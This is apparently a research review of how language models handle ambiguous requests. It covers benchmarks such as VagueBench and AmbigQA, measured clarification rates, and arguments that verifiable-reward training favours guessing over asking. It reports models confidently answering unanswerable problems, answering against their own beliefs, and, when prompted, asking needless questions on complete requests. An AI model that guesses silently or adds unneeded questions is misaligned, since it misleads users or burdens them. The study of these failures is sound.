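Zhang, Qin and colleagues concluded that the models were poor at identifying ambiguity. But with the simplest prompt, a model that noticed a second reading and judged it too unlikely to ask about would still lose marks. All five models are also much weaker than those available in 2026.

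### Removing details from a complete request

When a real request is vague, only the person who wrote it knows what they wanted. *Don't Guess, Ask Wisely* (Zhang, Bao and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by starting with complete requests. Its benchmark, VagueBench, begins with over 100,000 queries to a commercial AI assistant from users who had agreed to research use. Filters excluded queries that were unsafe, of unsuitable length, greetings, dependent on an earlier conversation, or had too little detail to remove. About 5% of the queries remained, a total of 4,930.

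A language model then divided each query into intents (what the user wants done) and details (how to do it). The average query has 1.36 intents and 4.63 details. On a sample of 50 queries, the model's labels agreed with those of two human annotators almost as well as the annotators' labels agreed with each other (0.81 and 0.83, compared with 0.87, where 1 is complete agreement).

The query in the table below has one intent (to summarise the article) and two details (the format and the focus). Zhang, Bao and colleagues make it vaguer in two steps.

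| Version | Wording | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | "Help me summarize this article into five bullet points focusing on the economic implications" | Nothing |
| Intent-vague | "Work on this article, five bullet points, focusing on the economic implications" | The instruction to summarise |
| Fully vague | "Help me work on this article" | The instruction, the format and the focus |

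On average, the intent-vague version keeps 77% of the original information and the fully vague version keeps 19%. The researchers know exactly what they removed, so they can give it to a simulated user and measure how much of it a model recovers. They used 250 queries, each in all three versions, for testing and the other 4,680 to train a model to ask clarifying questions. Pu and colleagues' method for agent tasks and some benchmarks built from software tasks also remove known details.

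But a request with something missing isn't always unclear. The intent-vague version in the table still asks for five bullet points on the economic implications of an article, and almost anyone would take that as a request for a summary. A model that wrote one would do what the user wanted, but VagueBench would record that it should have asked. The fully vague version is unclear, because the user could want a summary, a translation or a rewrite.

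Zhang, Bao and colleagues had two graduate students judge whether 50 queries of each kind called for a question. The students thought the model should ask about at least 96% of the intent-vague queries and all of the fully vague ones. However, they saw the complete query next to the vague one, and anyone who has just read that the user wants a private room will tend to think the model should ask about it. The check confirms that information is missing, but it doesn't measure how often a model would guess correctly without it.

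The fully vague version of one restaurant query in VagueBench is "Palo Alto Japanese food". It omits that the user wants a business dinner near University Avenue, for about $120 per person and in a private room if possible. Many people who really type "Palo Alto Japanese food" probably just want a list of restaurants. VagueBench takes its users' wishes from people who wrote long, careful requests, but people who write short ones may want different things or may not have decided yet.

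In a separate analysis of 5,000 real queries to the assistant, Zhang, Bao and colleagues found that over half lacked critical information. The benchmark uses artificial queries because the real ones don't come with a record of what the users wanted.

### When "ambiguous" doesn't mean "ask"

In "She's from Boston", "Boston" could mean the town in Georgia. If only one speaker in 1,000 means that town, asking which Boston would raise the average score of a model with 90% accuracy by only 0.0009. Yet if requests are labelled by listing every possible reading, this sentence gets the same label as one with two equally likely readings.

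*Knowing but Not Showing* includes a harder case, "When does MasterChef Junior start in 2018?", because the programme had different broadcast dates in the US and the UK. Many real users mean each one, but each user probably wants the date for their own country. If an assistant has the user's location, it can usually just answer, and otherwise it can give both dates in a sentence. Whether the question is ambiguous therefore depends on the conversation as well as the words.

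Zhang and Choi point out that the likelihood of each reading varies with time, place and person, and that researchers can't realistically collect the true likelihoods. Instead, they looked for the AmbigQA reading that matched the answer in Natural Questions. This shows which reading one annotator chose, which may not be the one the searcher meant.

Some questions have several answers under a single interpretation. AmbigQA labels "Where is the oldest bristlecone pine tree located?" as ambiguous because the annotators found three answers, a peak, a state and a country. Lee, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Diversity is Not Ambiguity*, object that these all describe the same place. They call a question ambiguous only if its valid answers can't all be true under one interpretation. By this standard, 206 AmbigQA questions that earlier methods flagged as ambiguous are unambiguous.

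Their rule removes many unnecessary questions, but it ignores likelihood, so "She's from Boston" would still be ambiguous. It also doesn't cover most underspecified requests. Lee and colleagues classify "How should I organize my desk?" as unambiguous because different tips can all be good advice. They note that the same request is ambiguous under CLAMBER's categories because it lacks personal and practical details. A model that asked what the desk was for would therefore be correct on CLAMBER but asking unnecessarily on their benchmark.

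Even when the readings really differ, a clarifying question may not be the best reply. Zhang and Choi found that 44% of the ambiguities they examined in AmbigQA came from questions with several valid answers, such as "When did west germany win the world cup?" Their clarifying question was "Which time?", but a model could list all three years, 1954, 1974 and 1990.

Suppose a benchmark has 100 questions labelled "ambiguous". In 40 of them one reading is overwhelmingly likely, in another 30 a short list of answers covering the plausible readings would be enough, and the last 30 need a clarifying question. A model that handled all of them perfectly would ask for clarification on only those last 30. If the benchmark counted every response without a clarifying question as wrong, this model would fail on the other 70, and developers who trained a model to improve its score would teach it to ask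 too often.

These proportions are invented, but Zhang and Choi found that clarification helped with fewer than half of the examples in their question-answering and sentence-judging tests. This was partly because the models sometimes gave a wrong answer even after clarification, so the figure doesn't show how many of the labels were wrong.

Many of the labels also appear to mark real uncertainty. Min and colleagues looked at 15 ambiguous questions for which their system gave only one of the correct answers. In four of them, that answer was arguably the most likely, but in the other 11 they found it hard to prefer one answer to another. The sample is tiny, but it suggests that unlikely readings account for only some of the ambiguity in AmbigQA and so can't explain ask rates close to zero.

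### Ambiguous to people and ambiguous to models

A language model may not detect an ambiguity that a person would notice. Wildenburg, Hanna and Pezzelle (2024), in *Do Pre-Trained Language Models Detect and Understand Semantic Underspecification?*, collected 2,123 vague sentences and paired each with a more specific version. Most of the pairs come from edits that added missing information to sentences on wikiHow, a site of how-to guides. For example, "Don't spend too much" is paired with "Don't spend too much cash".

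When the prompt explicitly compared the vague and specific versions of a sentence, Mistral 7B, the best model tested, preferred the correct description of them 74% of the time. Without such guidance, the models interpreted the vague sentences much like the specific ones and showed little uncertainty. In "The bag is on the chair. It is green", either the bag or the chair could be green, and a model that settles on one by default has no reason to ask which is meant.

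Some researchers define ambiguity relative to a particular model. In *Aligning Language Models to Explicitly Handle Ambiguity* (2024), the model rewrites a question to make it more specific, for example turning "How many pages in a brave new world?" into a question about the 1932 edition of Aldous Huxley's book. The method then measures how much information the model gains from the rewrite and treats a large gain as a sign of ambiguity.

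Lee and colleagues object that such labels depend on which model one uses and may change when its developer updates it. A model-based measure can also miss the most dangerous cases. A model that has information about only one Clay Matthews will be confident that the user means him, and will give the wrong statistics to anyone who means the other. It makes more sense to base a benchmark's labels on what users could mean, and to use a model-based measure to find out which of those ambiguities a given model detects.

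People and models can also agree that a question is ambiguous but disagree about why. *Knowing but Not Showing* found that, on AmbigQA questions, models were more likely than people to say that several people or things shared a name, and less likely to say that the question left its scope open. For example, "Where did fighting happen in WWI?" could be answered with a continent or a single battle. A model that finds the wrong ambiguity will ask the wrong question. In CLAMBER, about 52% of the unhelpful questions that ChatGPT asked about missing details were about the wrong aspect of the request.

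### Using several answers to train a model

A dataset with several accepted answers can reward a model for asking a clarifying question, which would score 0 against a single stored answer, as in the US Open example. If a dataset has both dates for the Harry Potter film and the interpretation that goes with each, a developer can run the conversation twice, once with a user who means the premiere and once with a user who means the cinema release. A model that always answers "16 November" scores 0 in the first run and 1 in the second, an average of 0.5. A model that asks and then answers correctly scores 1 in both runs, minus any penalty for asking.

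The developer also needs a user's reply for each reading. Zhang and Choi had GPT-3.5 write these replies along with the clarifying question. Saparina and Lapata similarly prompted a model to write every possible answer to a clarifying question, covering all the readings. Questions with a single answer can teach a model when not to ask, because asking about them gains nothing.

Datasets with only one answer per question are much more common, so Min and colleagues used one to create more training data. They trained several models on AmbigQA, gave each one a question from Natural Questions with its known answer, and had it generate any further answers. If most of the models gave the same further answer, they added it to the training data. On ambiguous questions in the development set, this method scored 31.7 out of 100 for finding the right answers, compared with 29.8 for combining several models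 without the extra data.

Flaws in the list of readings carry over into this kind of training. In the Harry Potter example, the two runs count equally, as if half of all users wanted to know about the premiere. If only 5% did, always answering "16 November" would score 0.95, and asking could add at most 0.05 to that score. AmbigQA doesn't record these proportions, so a developer has to estimate them or accept that the model may learn to ask too often.

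Lists can also be incomplete or out of date. The AmbigQA annotators often missed answers that their partners found. An automatic check may mark a good question as useless if it asks about a reading that isn't on the list. For questions about the latest season of a TV series, the annotators listed at most three seasons from before 2018, so a model that correctly named a newer one would be marked wrong.

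A fixed list of interpretations suits a question about a film with two release dates better than a request for advice. VagueBench fixes shoppers' preferences in advance, but Zhang, Bao and colleagues acknowledge that these may emerge or change during a conversation. For example, someone who asks for a laptop may not have a budget in mind until the assistant asks about it.

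## How often models ask, and whether they notice the ambiguity

When requests are labelled as ambiguous or clear, researchers can measure how often a model asks a clarifying question and whether it asks about the ambiguous ones. In *CLAM*, Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2022) tested GPT-3 using 200 trivia questions and an ambiguous version of each. For example, "Where in England was Dame Judi Dench born?" became "Where in England was she born?" With a few examples in the prompt, GPT-3 could reliably tell the ambiguous versions from the originals. But when it was simply given a question to answer, it almost never asked for clarification, and telling it to ask about ambiguous questions helped only slightly. The researchers then made the model check each question for ambiguity before replying. They gave 1 point for a correct answer, or 0.8 if the model had first asked an unnecessary question. The check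 raised the average score from 0.34 to 0.54, while asking about every question scored 0.48.

Later studies agree that models rarely ask. The evidence that they notice the ambiguity is weaker.

### Clarifying questions in conversation

*Grounding Gaps in Language Model Generations* (Shaikh, Gligorić and colleagues, 2023) compared GPT-3.5 with people at the same points in the same conversations. The researchers used 100 conversations of each of three kinds: emotional support, English lessons, and attempts to persuade someone to give to charity. For each message from the supporter, teacher or persuader, the researchers gave GPT-3.5 the conversation up to that point and had it write the next message. GPT-4 then classified both sets of messages.

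| Conversation | People's messages with a clarifying question | GPT-3.5's |
|---|---|---|
| Emotional support | 3.1% | 0% |
| English lessons | 3.8% | 0.6% |
| Persuasion | 0.3% | 0% |

GPT-3.5 also acknowledged what the other person had said less often, and it asked fewer follow-up questions, which seek more information about something the speaker already understands. When Shaikh and colleagues told it to acknowledge more and to ask more follow-up and clarifying questions in the emotional support chats, follow-up questions rose from 11% of messages to 42%, above the human rate of 28%. Clarifying questions rose from zero to 1.2%, but GPT-3.5's agreement with the human supporters on when to ask them was slightly worse than chance.

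*Navigating Rifts in Human-LLM Grounding* (Shaikh, Mozannar and colleagues, 2025) studied real use in 55,344 public conversations with OpenAI's models and 13,100 from Microsoft's Bing Chat. For comparison, it included 490 conversations in which a person played the assistant. The models asked clarifying questions in 2% of their turns and their users did so in 6% of theirs, so the study's summary describes models as three times less likely than humans to start a clarification. But assistants and users have different roles, and the human assistants also asked clarifying questions in only 2% of their turns.

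The conversations differed more in how often users corrected a misunderstanding, with remarks like "I meant do it in JavaScript, not Python". Users did this in 18% of their turns with a model and 3% of their turns with a human assistant. Some of this gap may come from differences in the tasks. In the public conversations, the chance that a user's message was a correction or a rephrased request rose from 12% at the start to 30% right after another such message. The first misunderstanding may not have caused the second, since some requests are harder than others.

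The rate per turn doesn't show whether models ask when they should, because most turns may be clear. Shaikh and colleagues therefore built the RIFTS benchmark from 1,740 real opening messages. They trained a model to predict from the message alone how the user would continue, and kept messages for which its prediction was confident and correct. On average, seven models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, asked a clarifying question in response to 2.0% of the messages after which users had to correct the assistant or start again, and 3.1% of those after which users sought or gave clarification.

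Some of these messages clearly call for a clarifying question. "I need to remove a heart", for example, could be about surgery, a playing card or a "like" on social media. But a model also loses points on RIFTS for answering "What causes tailbone pain?" without asking anything, though many people who type that would be happy with a list of common causes.

### Recognising ambiguity without asking about it

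*Knowing but Not Showing*, published by Jinyan Su and Claire Cardie in May 2026, tested ten models on 1,000 questions from AmbigQA, the dataset of real Google questions. Annotators had labelled 575 of them ambiguous and 425 clear. In one test, the models were asked to judge whether each question was ambiguous. In another, they were just asked to answer it, and a separate model checked their replies for clarifying questions.

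Eight of the ten models recognised between 60% and 80% of the ambiguous questions as ambiguous. When answering these questions, no model asked for clarification on more than 4.9% of them, and seven asked on fewer than 1%. The table shows six of the models.

| Model | Judged ambiguous: ambiguous questions | Judged ambiguous: clear questions | Asked about: ambiguous questions | Asked about: clear questions |
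|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 80.3% | 61.9% | 0.5% | 0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 75.5% | 51.8% | 0.3% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 69.7% | 68.2% | 1.9% | 2.8% |
| Claude Haiku | 68.7% | 61.6% | 4.9% | 5.4% |
| Claude Sonnet | 54.8% | 30.4% | 2.3% | 0.2% |
| GPT-4 | 15.0% | 5.9% | 0.5% | 0% |

The models recognised less ambiguity than the first column suggests, because most of them also called many of the clear questions ambiguous. Qwen2.5-14B called clear questions ambiguous almost as often as it did ambiguous ones, so its judgements were little better than chance. Across all ten models, the average gap between the first two columns was only 12 percentage points. Some of the supposedly clear questions that models called ambiguous may really be ambiguous, since AmbigQA's annotators often missed answers that their partners found, but the models still recognised ambiguity inconsistently at best.

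Claude Haiku asked for clarification most often, but slightly more on clear questions than on ambiguous ones. Its ask rate of 4.9% therefore doesn't show that it was responding to ambiguity. Claude Sonnet asked less often but much more selectively.

Su and Cardie also repeated both tests with relevant Wikipedia passages in the prompt. The highest ask rate on ambiguous questions fell from 4.9% to 2.4%, and Claude Sonnet's fell from 2.3% to 0.3%. The passages can't show which Clay Matthews the user meant, so clarifying questions should still be nearly as useful. The rates may have fallen because the passages made the ambiguous questions look easier to answer.

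Su and Cardie conclude that the passages did little to help models recognise ambiguity, because the share of ambiguous questions they recognised mostly stayed flat or fell. But the models also mislabelled fewer clear questions as ambiguous. The gap between how often they labelled ambiguous and clear questions as ambiguous widened for nine of the ten models, and the average gap rose from 12 points to 21. With the passages, the models distinguished the two kinds of question better while asking even less, which is stronger evidence for "knowing but not showing" than the 60% to 80% recognition rates.

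The OpenAI and Qwen models in this study were more than a year old when it appeared. The Claude models may have been newer, because they are labeled version 3.5 in the text but version 4.5 in one table.

### Newer models and vaguer requests

VagueBench measures how often more recent models ask clarifying questions. Its intent-vague requests don't state what the user wants done, and its fully vague ones also leave out most of the details. Zhang, Bao and colleagues tested seven models on 250 requests of each kind.

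| Model | Asked about intent-vague requests | Asked about fully vague requests |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 8.8% | 8.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.4% | 3.6% |
| GPT-oss-120B | 2.0% | 3.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | 1.6% | 10.8% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 1.6% | 2.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 1.2% | 1.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.8% | 1.2% |

GPT-5.4 asked nearly seven times as often when the details were missing too, so it asked more when more was unclear. Claude Sonnet 4.6 asked about both kinds of request equally often. Both models still answered about nine in ten fully vague requests, such as "Help me work on this article", without asking first. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have all released newer models since, which may ask at different rates.

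Zhang, Bao and colleagues also tested GPT-5.4 on AmbigQA, where it asked for clarification on 5.1% of the ambiguous questions. GPT-4.1's rate in *Knowing but Not Showing* was 0.3%, though differences between the two experiments could explain some of the gap. GPT-5.4 was also fairly selective. Its scores imply that roughly two-thirds or more of its clarifying questions were about ambiguous requests, which make up about half of the data.

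A developer who wants more questions can ask for them in the prompt. Zhang, Bao and colleagues tested this with Qwen3.5-27B. They also tried Uncertainty of Thoughts, a method in which the model plans ahead to find questions that would reduce its uncertainty.

| Qwen3.5-27B | Complete requests | Intent-vague | Fully vague |
|---|---|---|---|
| No special prompt | 1.6% | 1.6% | 2.0% |
| Prompt encouraging questions | 42.8% | 38.4% | 47.2% |
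| Uncertainty of Thoughts | 56.4% | 58.8% | 62.4% |

The prompt made the model ask far more often, but it asked about complete requests slightly more often than about intent-vague ones. A user who gave all the necessary details would have faced a needless question more than 40% of the time. Zhang, Bao and colleagues interpret the increase as a sign that the model could already ask but that something suppressed this ability. The model can write clarifying questions when encouraged, but the figures don't show that it can tell when a request needs one.

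### Three reasons for a low ask rate

A model that rarely asks clarifying questions may not notice the ambiguity, may notice it but answer anyway, or may correctly judge that one reading is much more likely than the others. The first case calls for better detection and the second for different incentives, while the third needs no remedy.

Any of these can produce the same low number, so an experiment that counts questions also has to show that the model can detect the ambiguity and that the request has no obvious reading.

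| Experiment | Could the models detect the ambiguity? | Could one reading have dominated? |
|---|---|---|
| Kuhn and colleagues | Yes, with examples in the prompt | Rarely |
| *Knowing but Not Showing* | Somewhat better than chance | For some questions |
| RIFTS | No evidence either way | For some messages |
| VagueBench | Little direct evidence | Often for intent-vague requests, less often for fully vague ones |

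Kuhn and colleagues' experiment comes closest to separating a failure to act on ambiguity from a failure to notice it. No sensible reader would assume that "she" in "Where in England was she born?" means Judi Dench. The same model, GPT-3, could identify such questions when prompted, which rules out a simple inability to detect the ambiguity. However, GPT-3 is now very old, and the questions were unusually easy to recognise as incomplete.

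*Knowing but Not Showing* can't fully establish whether models rarely ask because they don't notice the ambiguity, because they ignore it, or because one reading is much more likely than the others. GPT-4o distinguished ambiguous questions from clear ones to some extent but almost never asked, so it probably ignored some ambiguities that it could have detected. But the results for Qwen2.5-14B without the passages could be explained just as well by the model not noticing the ambiguity. AmbigQA's labels don't show how likely each reading is, though a small check by Min and colleagues suggests that dominant readings can't explain ask rates below 1%.

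On VagueBench, sensible guessing probably explains much of why models don't ask about intent-vague requests, because the remaining details can reveal the intent. Missing intent also hurt Qwen3.5-27B's answers less than missing details did. Zhang, Bao and colleagues scored how well each answer matched what the user wanted, from 0 to 1. The model scored 0.58 on complete requests, 0.49 on intent-vague ones and 0.38 on fully vague ones. Good guessing is a much less plausible explanation for not asking about fully vague requests, but the benchmark doesn't test whether the models knew that anything was missing.

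Experiments that test whether models detect ambiguity tell the model to look for it. A model may detect an ambiguity only when asked about it, just as a person told to look for spelling mistakes will find some that they would miss in ordinary reading. "Noticing but not acting" could therefore mean that a model considered both readings while writing its answer, or that it could have found the second reading but never looked. Comparing the model's judgements with its answers can't show which happened.

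A low ask rate also doesn't mean that a model silently assumed an interpretation the rest of the time. The model might give both release dates of the *Harry Potter* film, or say which one it has chosen, and either reply is often the best one. Su and Cardie would classify both replies as answers, just like a reply that gives one date without comment. VagueBench similarly records only whether the model asked or answered. Neither study measures how often models leave the user unaware of another reading.

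Finally, asking helps less when the model is unlikely to know the answer. When Su and Cardie replaced the ambiguous questions with versions that spelled out a single reading, GPT-4.1 answered only 55% of them correctly.

### How often people ask

People don't question every ambiguity either. Madge, Purver and Poesio (2025), in *Referential ambiguity and clarification requests*, studied about 100 conversations between pairs of people playing Minecraft. In each pair, one player knew what the finished structure should look like and gave instructions, and the other placed the blocks. Experts had marked 16 phrases that could refer to more than one object or place, such as "the red end" of a structure with two red ends. The players didn't ask directly about any of them.

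More than three-quarters of the conversations contained a clarifying question, so people weren't generally reluctant to ask. But they mostly asked about missing details, with questions like "what color blocks?"

The builders also tended to act first and then check, placing some blocks and asking "like that?" This suits a game in which the architect can see a mistake and the builder can fix it quickly, but it sometimes went wrong. After the instruction "now the same thing on the other side", one builder guessed and later had to make extensive changes. When Madge and colleagues gave a model the same instruction, it asked whether to mirror the blocks across the middle.

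The models asked about between zero and five of the 16 ambiguous phrases, and Llama 3.3 70B asked about the most. Madge and colleagues had told the models that they must ask if an instruction was potentially unclear, so five out of 16 is low, and the results are weak evidence of how often the models would ask by default. With only 16 phrases and one person judging the models' questions, small differences between models mean very little.

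The human rates in the earlier studies, between 0.3% and 3.8%, are shares of all turns, while the models' rates on AmbigQA and VagueBench cover only requests that researchers consider unclear. Comparing them directly would therefore understate how often people ask about unclear requests relative to models. If one turn in 20 were unclear and a person asked about half of those, they would ask in only 2.5% of turns. A model that asked about 2.5% of unclear requests would ask about them one-twentieth as often as that person.

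*Grounding Gaps* offers the fairest comparison between people and GPT-3.5. Given the same conversations, people asked clarifying questions more often. According to the Minecraft study, however, models should not aim to ask about every ambiguous phrase.

### What wrong assumptions cost

*LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban and Hayashi, 2025) tested models with a simulated user who knew everything the model needed but revealed it bit by bit. It split 600 complete instructions, taken from existing tests of programming, database queries, arithmetic and other tasks, into small pieces. One begins with "How long before Jay's ready for the snowball fight?" Later messages reveal that Jay makes 20 snowballs an hour, needs 60 and loses two every 15 minutes because they melt. The user revealed at most one piece per turn, and the model could answer, ask a question or discuss the problem.

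All 15 models did worse when the user revealed the instruction in pieces than when they received it complete, and their scores fell by an average of 39%. Missing information can't explain the final result, because by the end the user had revealed every piece unless the model had already answered correctly. Dividing up the instructions explains little of the drop, since the models kept 95.1% of their original score when they received all the pieces at once as a list.

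Laban and Hayashi attribute the loss largely to models answering too early. The models filled the gaps with assumptions, then relied on their earlier attempts even after the user had supplied the real details. A further experiment on four of the tasks supports this explanation. In it, the user repeated everything in a single message at the end of the conversation.

| How the model received the instruction | GPT-4o mini | GPT-4o |
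|---|---|---|
| Complete, in the original wording | 86.8 | 93.0 |
| Complete, as a list of pieces | 84.4 | 90.9 |
| One piece at a time | 50.4 | 59.1 |
| One piece at a time, then everything repeated | 66.5 | 76.6 |

The repetition recovered about half of GPT-4o's loss and slightly less than half of GPT-4o mini's. The rest remained even though the last message contained all the information that had been enough when given alone. The only difference was the earlier conversation, including the model's own mistaken attempts. A model may therefore still perform worse after a user corrects its wrong assumption, which weakens the case for guessing first on complex tasks.

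The experiment didn't compare models that asked with models that guessed, so it isn't a direct test of clarifying questions. It also gives a reason for caution about asking. GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini became much less reliable even when the instruction came in only two pieces, and a clarifying question always spreads the information over at least two messages. But a model that asks before attempting an answer has no wrong attempt to build on. The simulated users were also more orderly than real ones, who may forget a detail or give up.

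*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial in which 1,298 adults in the UK read descriptions of medical problems and had to decide what kind of care they needed and name the conditions that might be responsible. Some used GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, while a control group used whatever they normally would, most often a search engine or a trusted website.

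When the models received the full description directly, they named at least one relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. People using the same models did so in fewer than 34.5% of cases, and did worse than the control group. Zhang, Bao and colleagues, in their VagueBench paper, attribute this drop to omitted symptoms, but the trial's other figures show that omission can explain only part of it.

The models mentioned a relevant condition in 65.7% to 73.2% of conversations, or about 69% on average. So about 26 points of the total fall of at least 60 percentage points came from conversations where the model mentioned no relevant condition. The other 34 or more came from conversations where people saw a relevant condition but didn't include it in their answer.

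Missing information explains some of the first part. Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations closely and found that 16 began with an incomplete description. In seven of those, the person mentioned more symptoms later, sometimes because the model asked. The models also misunderstood messages and gave inconsistent advice. Two people described symptoms of the same kind of brain haemorrhage in very similar words, but one reply recommended emergency care and the other recommended lying down in a dark room.

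Missing details may have contributed to the later losses too. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, and only 34% of those suggestions were correct. With more symptoms, a model might have given a shorter, more accurate list that was easier to choose from. The trial can't show how much this would have helped, because the researchers didn't vary how many questions the models asked.

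Bean and colleagues note that doctors interview patients because patients may not know which symptoms matter. A model that asked similar questions could recover some of what people leave out, but it would also have to explain its conclusion clearly enough for them to act on it. The trial took place in late 2024, and newer models may be better at both asking and explaining.

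## Why single-turn training with fixed answers favours guessing

One explanation for why language models rarely ask is that their training rewards guesses and never rewards questions. The argument has five premises:

1. Each reply gets its score immediately, before the user can respond.
2. A clarifying question never matches the stored answer, so it scores zero.
3. A guess sometimes matches the stored answer.
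4. Training makes replies that score above average more likely.
5. The resulting habit carries over to requests that really are ambiguous.

Simple arithmetic settles most of the first four. The last depends on experiments, and nearly all of those measure abstention rather than asking.

### Why a guess outscores a question

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) point out in *Beyond Binary Rewards* that the usual verifiable reward gives a lucky guess the same score as a well-founded answer, and gives an abstention 0, the same as a wrong answer. A clarifying question also scores 0.

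A guess that is right with probability *p* scores *p* on average, while a question scores 0, so guessing scores higher whenever *p* is above zero. In the earlier 60:40 example, guessing scores 0.54. Asking would score 0.90 minus the penalty for the question if the user could reply, but in single-turn training it scores 0.

The second premise needs a qualification, because a reply can contain both an answer and a question, as in "Alexander Zverev, if you mean the men's tennis. Or did you mean the golf?" A checker that looks for the stored answer anywhere in the reply, like the one Kuhn and colleagues used for their trivia questions, would give this full marks. The argument therefore explains why a model doesn't stop to ask, but not why it would leave its assumption unstated, since stating it wouldn't lower the score.

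The first premise doesn't hold for agents that take many steps before being scored, but delaying the score helps less than one might expect. Sin, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Lazy Agents Answer Against Their Own Beliefs*, trained models on visual puzzles, such as finding an object under one of four cups. An agent that has lifted two cups without finding it can guess between the other two, or lift one more and be certain. Lifting another cup is better on average, but the guess is right half the time, and the final score then reinforces it as strongly as an answer based on evidence.

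Before this training, the models gave between 64% and 97% of their answers too early on one group of puzzles. Training them only on the final outcome made them less accurate on average. The models gathered evidence by looking and never asked a person anything, but a model that could ask would face a similar choice between answering now and finding out more.

### A question in a group of eight replies

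Suppose a model in group-relative training samples eight replies to one prompt: four right answers, three wrong answers and one clarifying question. The average score is 4/8 = 0.5.

| Kind of reply | Number | Score | Score minus average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answer | 4 | 1 | +0.5 |
| Wrong answer | 3 | 0 | −0.5 |
| Clarifying question | 1 | 0 | −0.5 |

The question gets the same penalty as a wrong answer. (Dividing by the standard deviation, which is also 0.5, doubles the figures in the last column but doesn't change the comparison.) Answering still scores higher on average, at about +0.07 across the seven answers, because more of them are right than wrong.

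Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, derive a formula that covers this case. In a group of *n* replies, let *k* be questions that score 0, and let each of the others be an answer that is right with probability *p*. Without the division by the standard deviation, the average push is

question: −p(n − k)/n

answer: +pk/n

With n = 8, k = 1 and p = 4/7, this gives the −0.5 and +0.07 above. Questions are penalised less on harder prompts. If only one of the seven answers is right, the question gets −0.125. If none is right, all eight replies score 0 and the model learns nothing from the group.

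Training can't reinforce asking if the model never samples a question. At GPT-4.1's ask rate of 0.3% in *Knowing but Not Showing*, only about 2.4% of groups of eight sampled replies would contain a clarifying question, so a developer who wanted to reward questions would rarely find one to reward. Asking can also become rarer when no group contains a question, because the probabilities of all possible replies add up to 1, and making successful answers more likely leaves less probability for everything else.

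Bottman and Oblomkov tested a similar calculation with "I don't know" in place of a question. They trained a small Qwen model on grade-school maths problems. When it answered, it was initially right 70% of the time. A right answer earned 1 point, "I don't know" earned 0, and a wrong answer lost λ points. If p is the probability of being right, answering earned p − λ(1 − p) on average, so abstaining should earn more once λ is greater than p/(1 − p), or about 2.3 for this model.

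In two runs with a penalty of about 9, the model ended up answering at most 3% of the problems. In one run with a penalty of about 3, slightly past the predicted threshold, it kept answering. Bottman and Oblomkov's explanation is that accuracy can improve during training, which moves the threshold. The ordinary reward has no penalty for wrong answers (λ = 0), so neither abstaining nor asking raises the expected reward as long as the model has some chance of being right.

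### Does the habit carry over?

Most questions with fixed answers are clear, and a model should answer them without asking for clarification. Training on them becomes a problem only if the model also learns to skip clarifying questions when a request needs one.

Bottman and Oblomkov saw another habit spread quickly. They trained a coding model to say whether short Python programs were correct or buggy, and to give a counterexample for each bug. In one run, they used only buggy programs. The model called 80% of correct programs correct before training and none after 30 steps, although the training had never rewarded it for calling a correct program buggy.

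In *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, Song, Shi and Zhao (2025) trained four small models on about 40,000 competition maths problems, all with answers, and then tested them on unanswerable problems. The prompts told the models to reply "I don't know" if they didn't know the answer. On a set of unanswerable word problems, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct gave that reply 30% of the time before training and 8% afterwards.

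In one example, someone writes consecutive positive integers on a blackboard and erases one, leaving numbers with an average of 35 7/17. The original problem also said the integers began with 1. Without that fact, nobody can work out which number was erased, but a model with the standard training assumed there were 18 integers and answered 37.

Every problem in this training had an answer, so the training never directly penalised a model for refusing an unanswerable one. The fall in Qwen's refusal rate on unanswerable problems, from 30% to 8%, is therefore good evidence that the habit of guessing carries over to them. But Qwen already failed to say "I don't know" to 70% of these problems before the training, so most of the habit must have come from somewhere else.

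### Which stage of training is responsible

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models on over 35,000 questions that they shouldn't answer outright. It also compared copies of Tülu 3, an open model, released after each stage of its training. On most kinds of question, Tülu abstained more often after fine-tuning on example dialogues and after training on preference labels. Training with a verifiable reward then made it abstain less.

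Questions with details missing from their context were an exception. Tülu became much worse at these in the first stage, when it was imitating example dialogues without any reward. Kirichenko and colleagues suggest that the examples contained too few such questions.

They also compared two reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before answering, with the ordinary models they were built from. The reasoning models abstained 24% less on average. *Missing Premise exacerbates Overthinking* (Fan, Li and colleagues, 2025) found a similar difference on 582 grade-school maths problems with a necessary number removed. *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Tu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) counted how many factual questions models left unanswered.

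| Study and measure | Ordinary model | Reasoning model |
|---|---|---|
| Fan and colleagues: abstained or asked for the missing number | Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct: 44.0% | DeepSeek's Qwen2.5-32B: 24.6% |
| Same measure | Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct: 44.0% | s1.1-32B: 16.0% |
| Tu and colleagues: questions left unanswered | Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct: 2,492 | Trained by imitation: 76 |
| Same measure | Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct: 2,492 | Trained by reinforcement learning: 63 |
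| Same measure, different set of questions | DeepSeek-V3: 480 | DeepSeek-R1, trained by reinforcement learning: 81 |

Both reasoning models in the Fan rows and the one in Tu and colleagues' imitation row learned by copying solutions from other reasoning models. Imitation alone cut the number of unanswered factual questions almost as much as reinforcement learning did. The habit therefore doesn't require a verifiable reward at every step. Such rewards could still be the original cause, because the imitating models copied solutions from DeepSeek-R1, which had itself been trained with reinforcement learning.

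Reasoning training doesn't always make models less cautious. On Fan and colleagues' problems, OpenAI's o1 abstained or asked for the missing number 55.7% of the time, compared with 46.9% for GPT-4o. Answering more questions can also be an improvement. On the factual questions that both DeepSeek models attempted, R1 was right 34.6% of the time, compared with 27.5% for V3.

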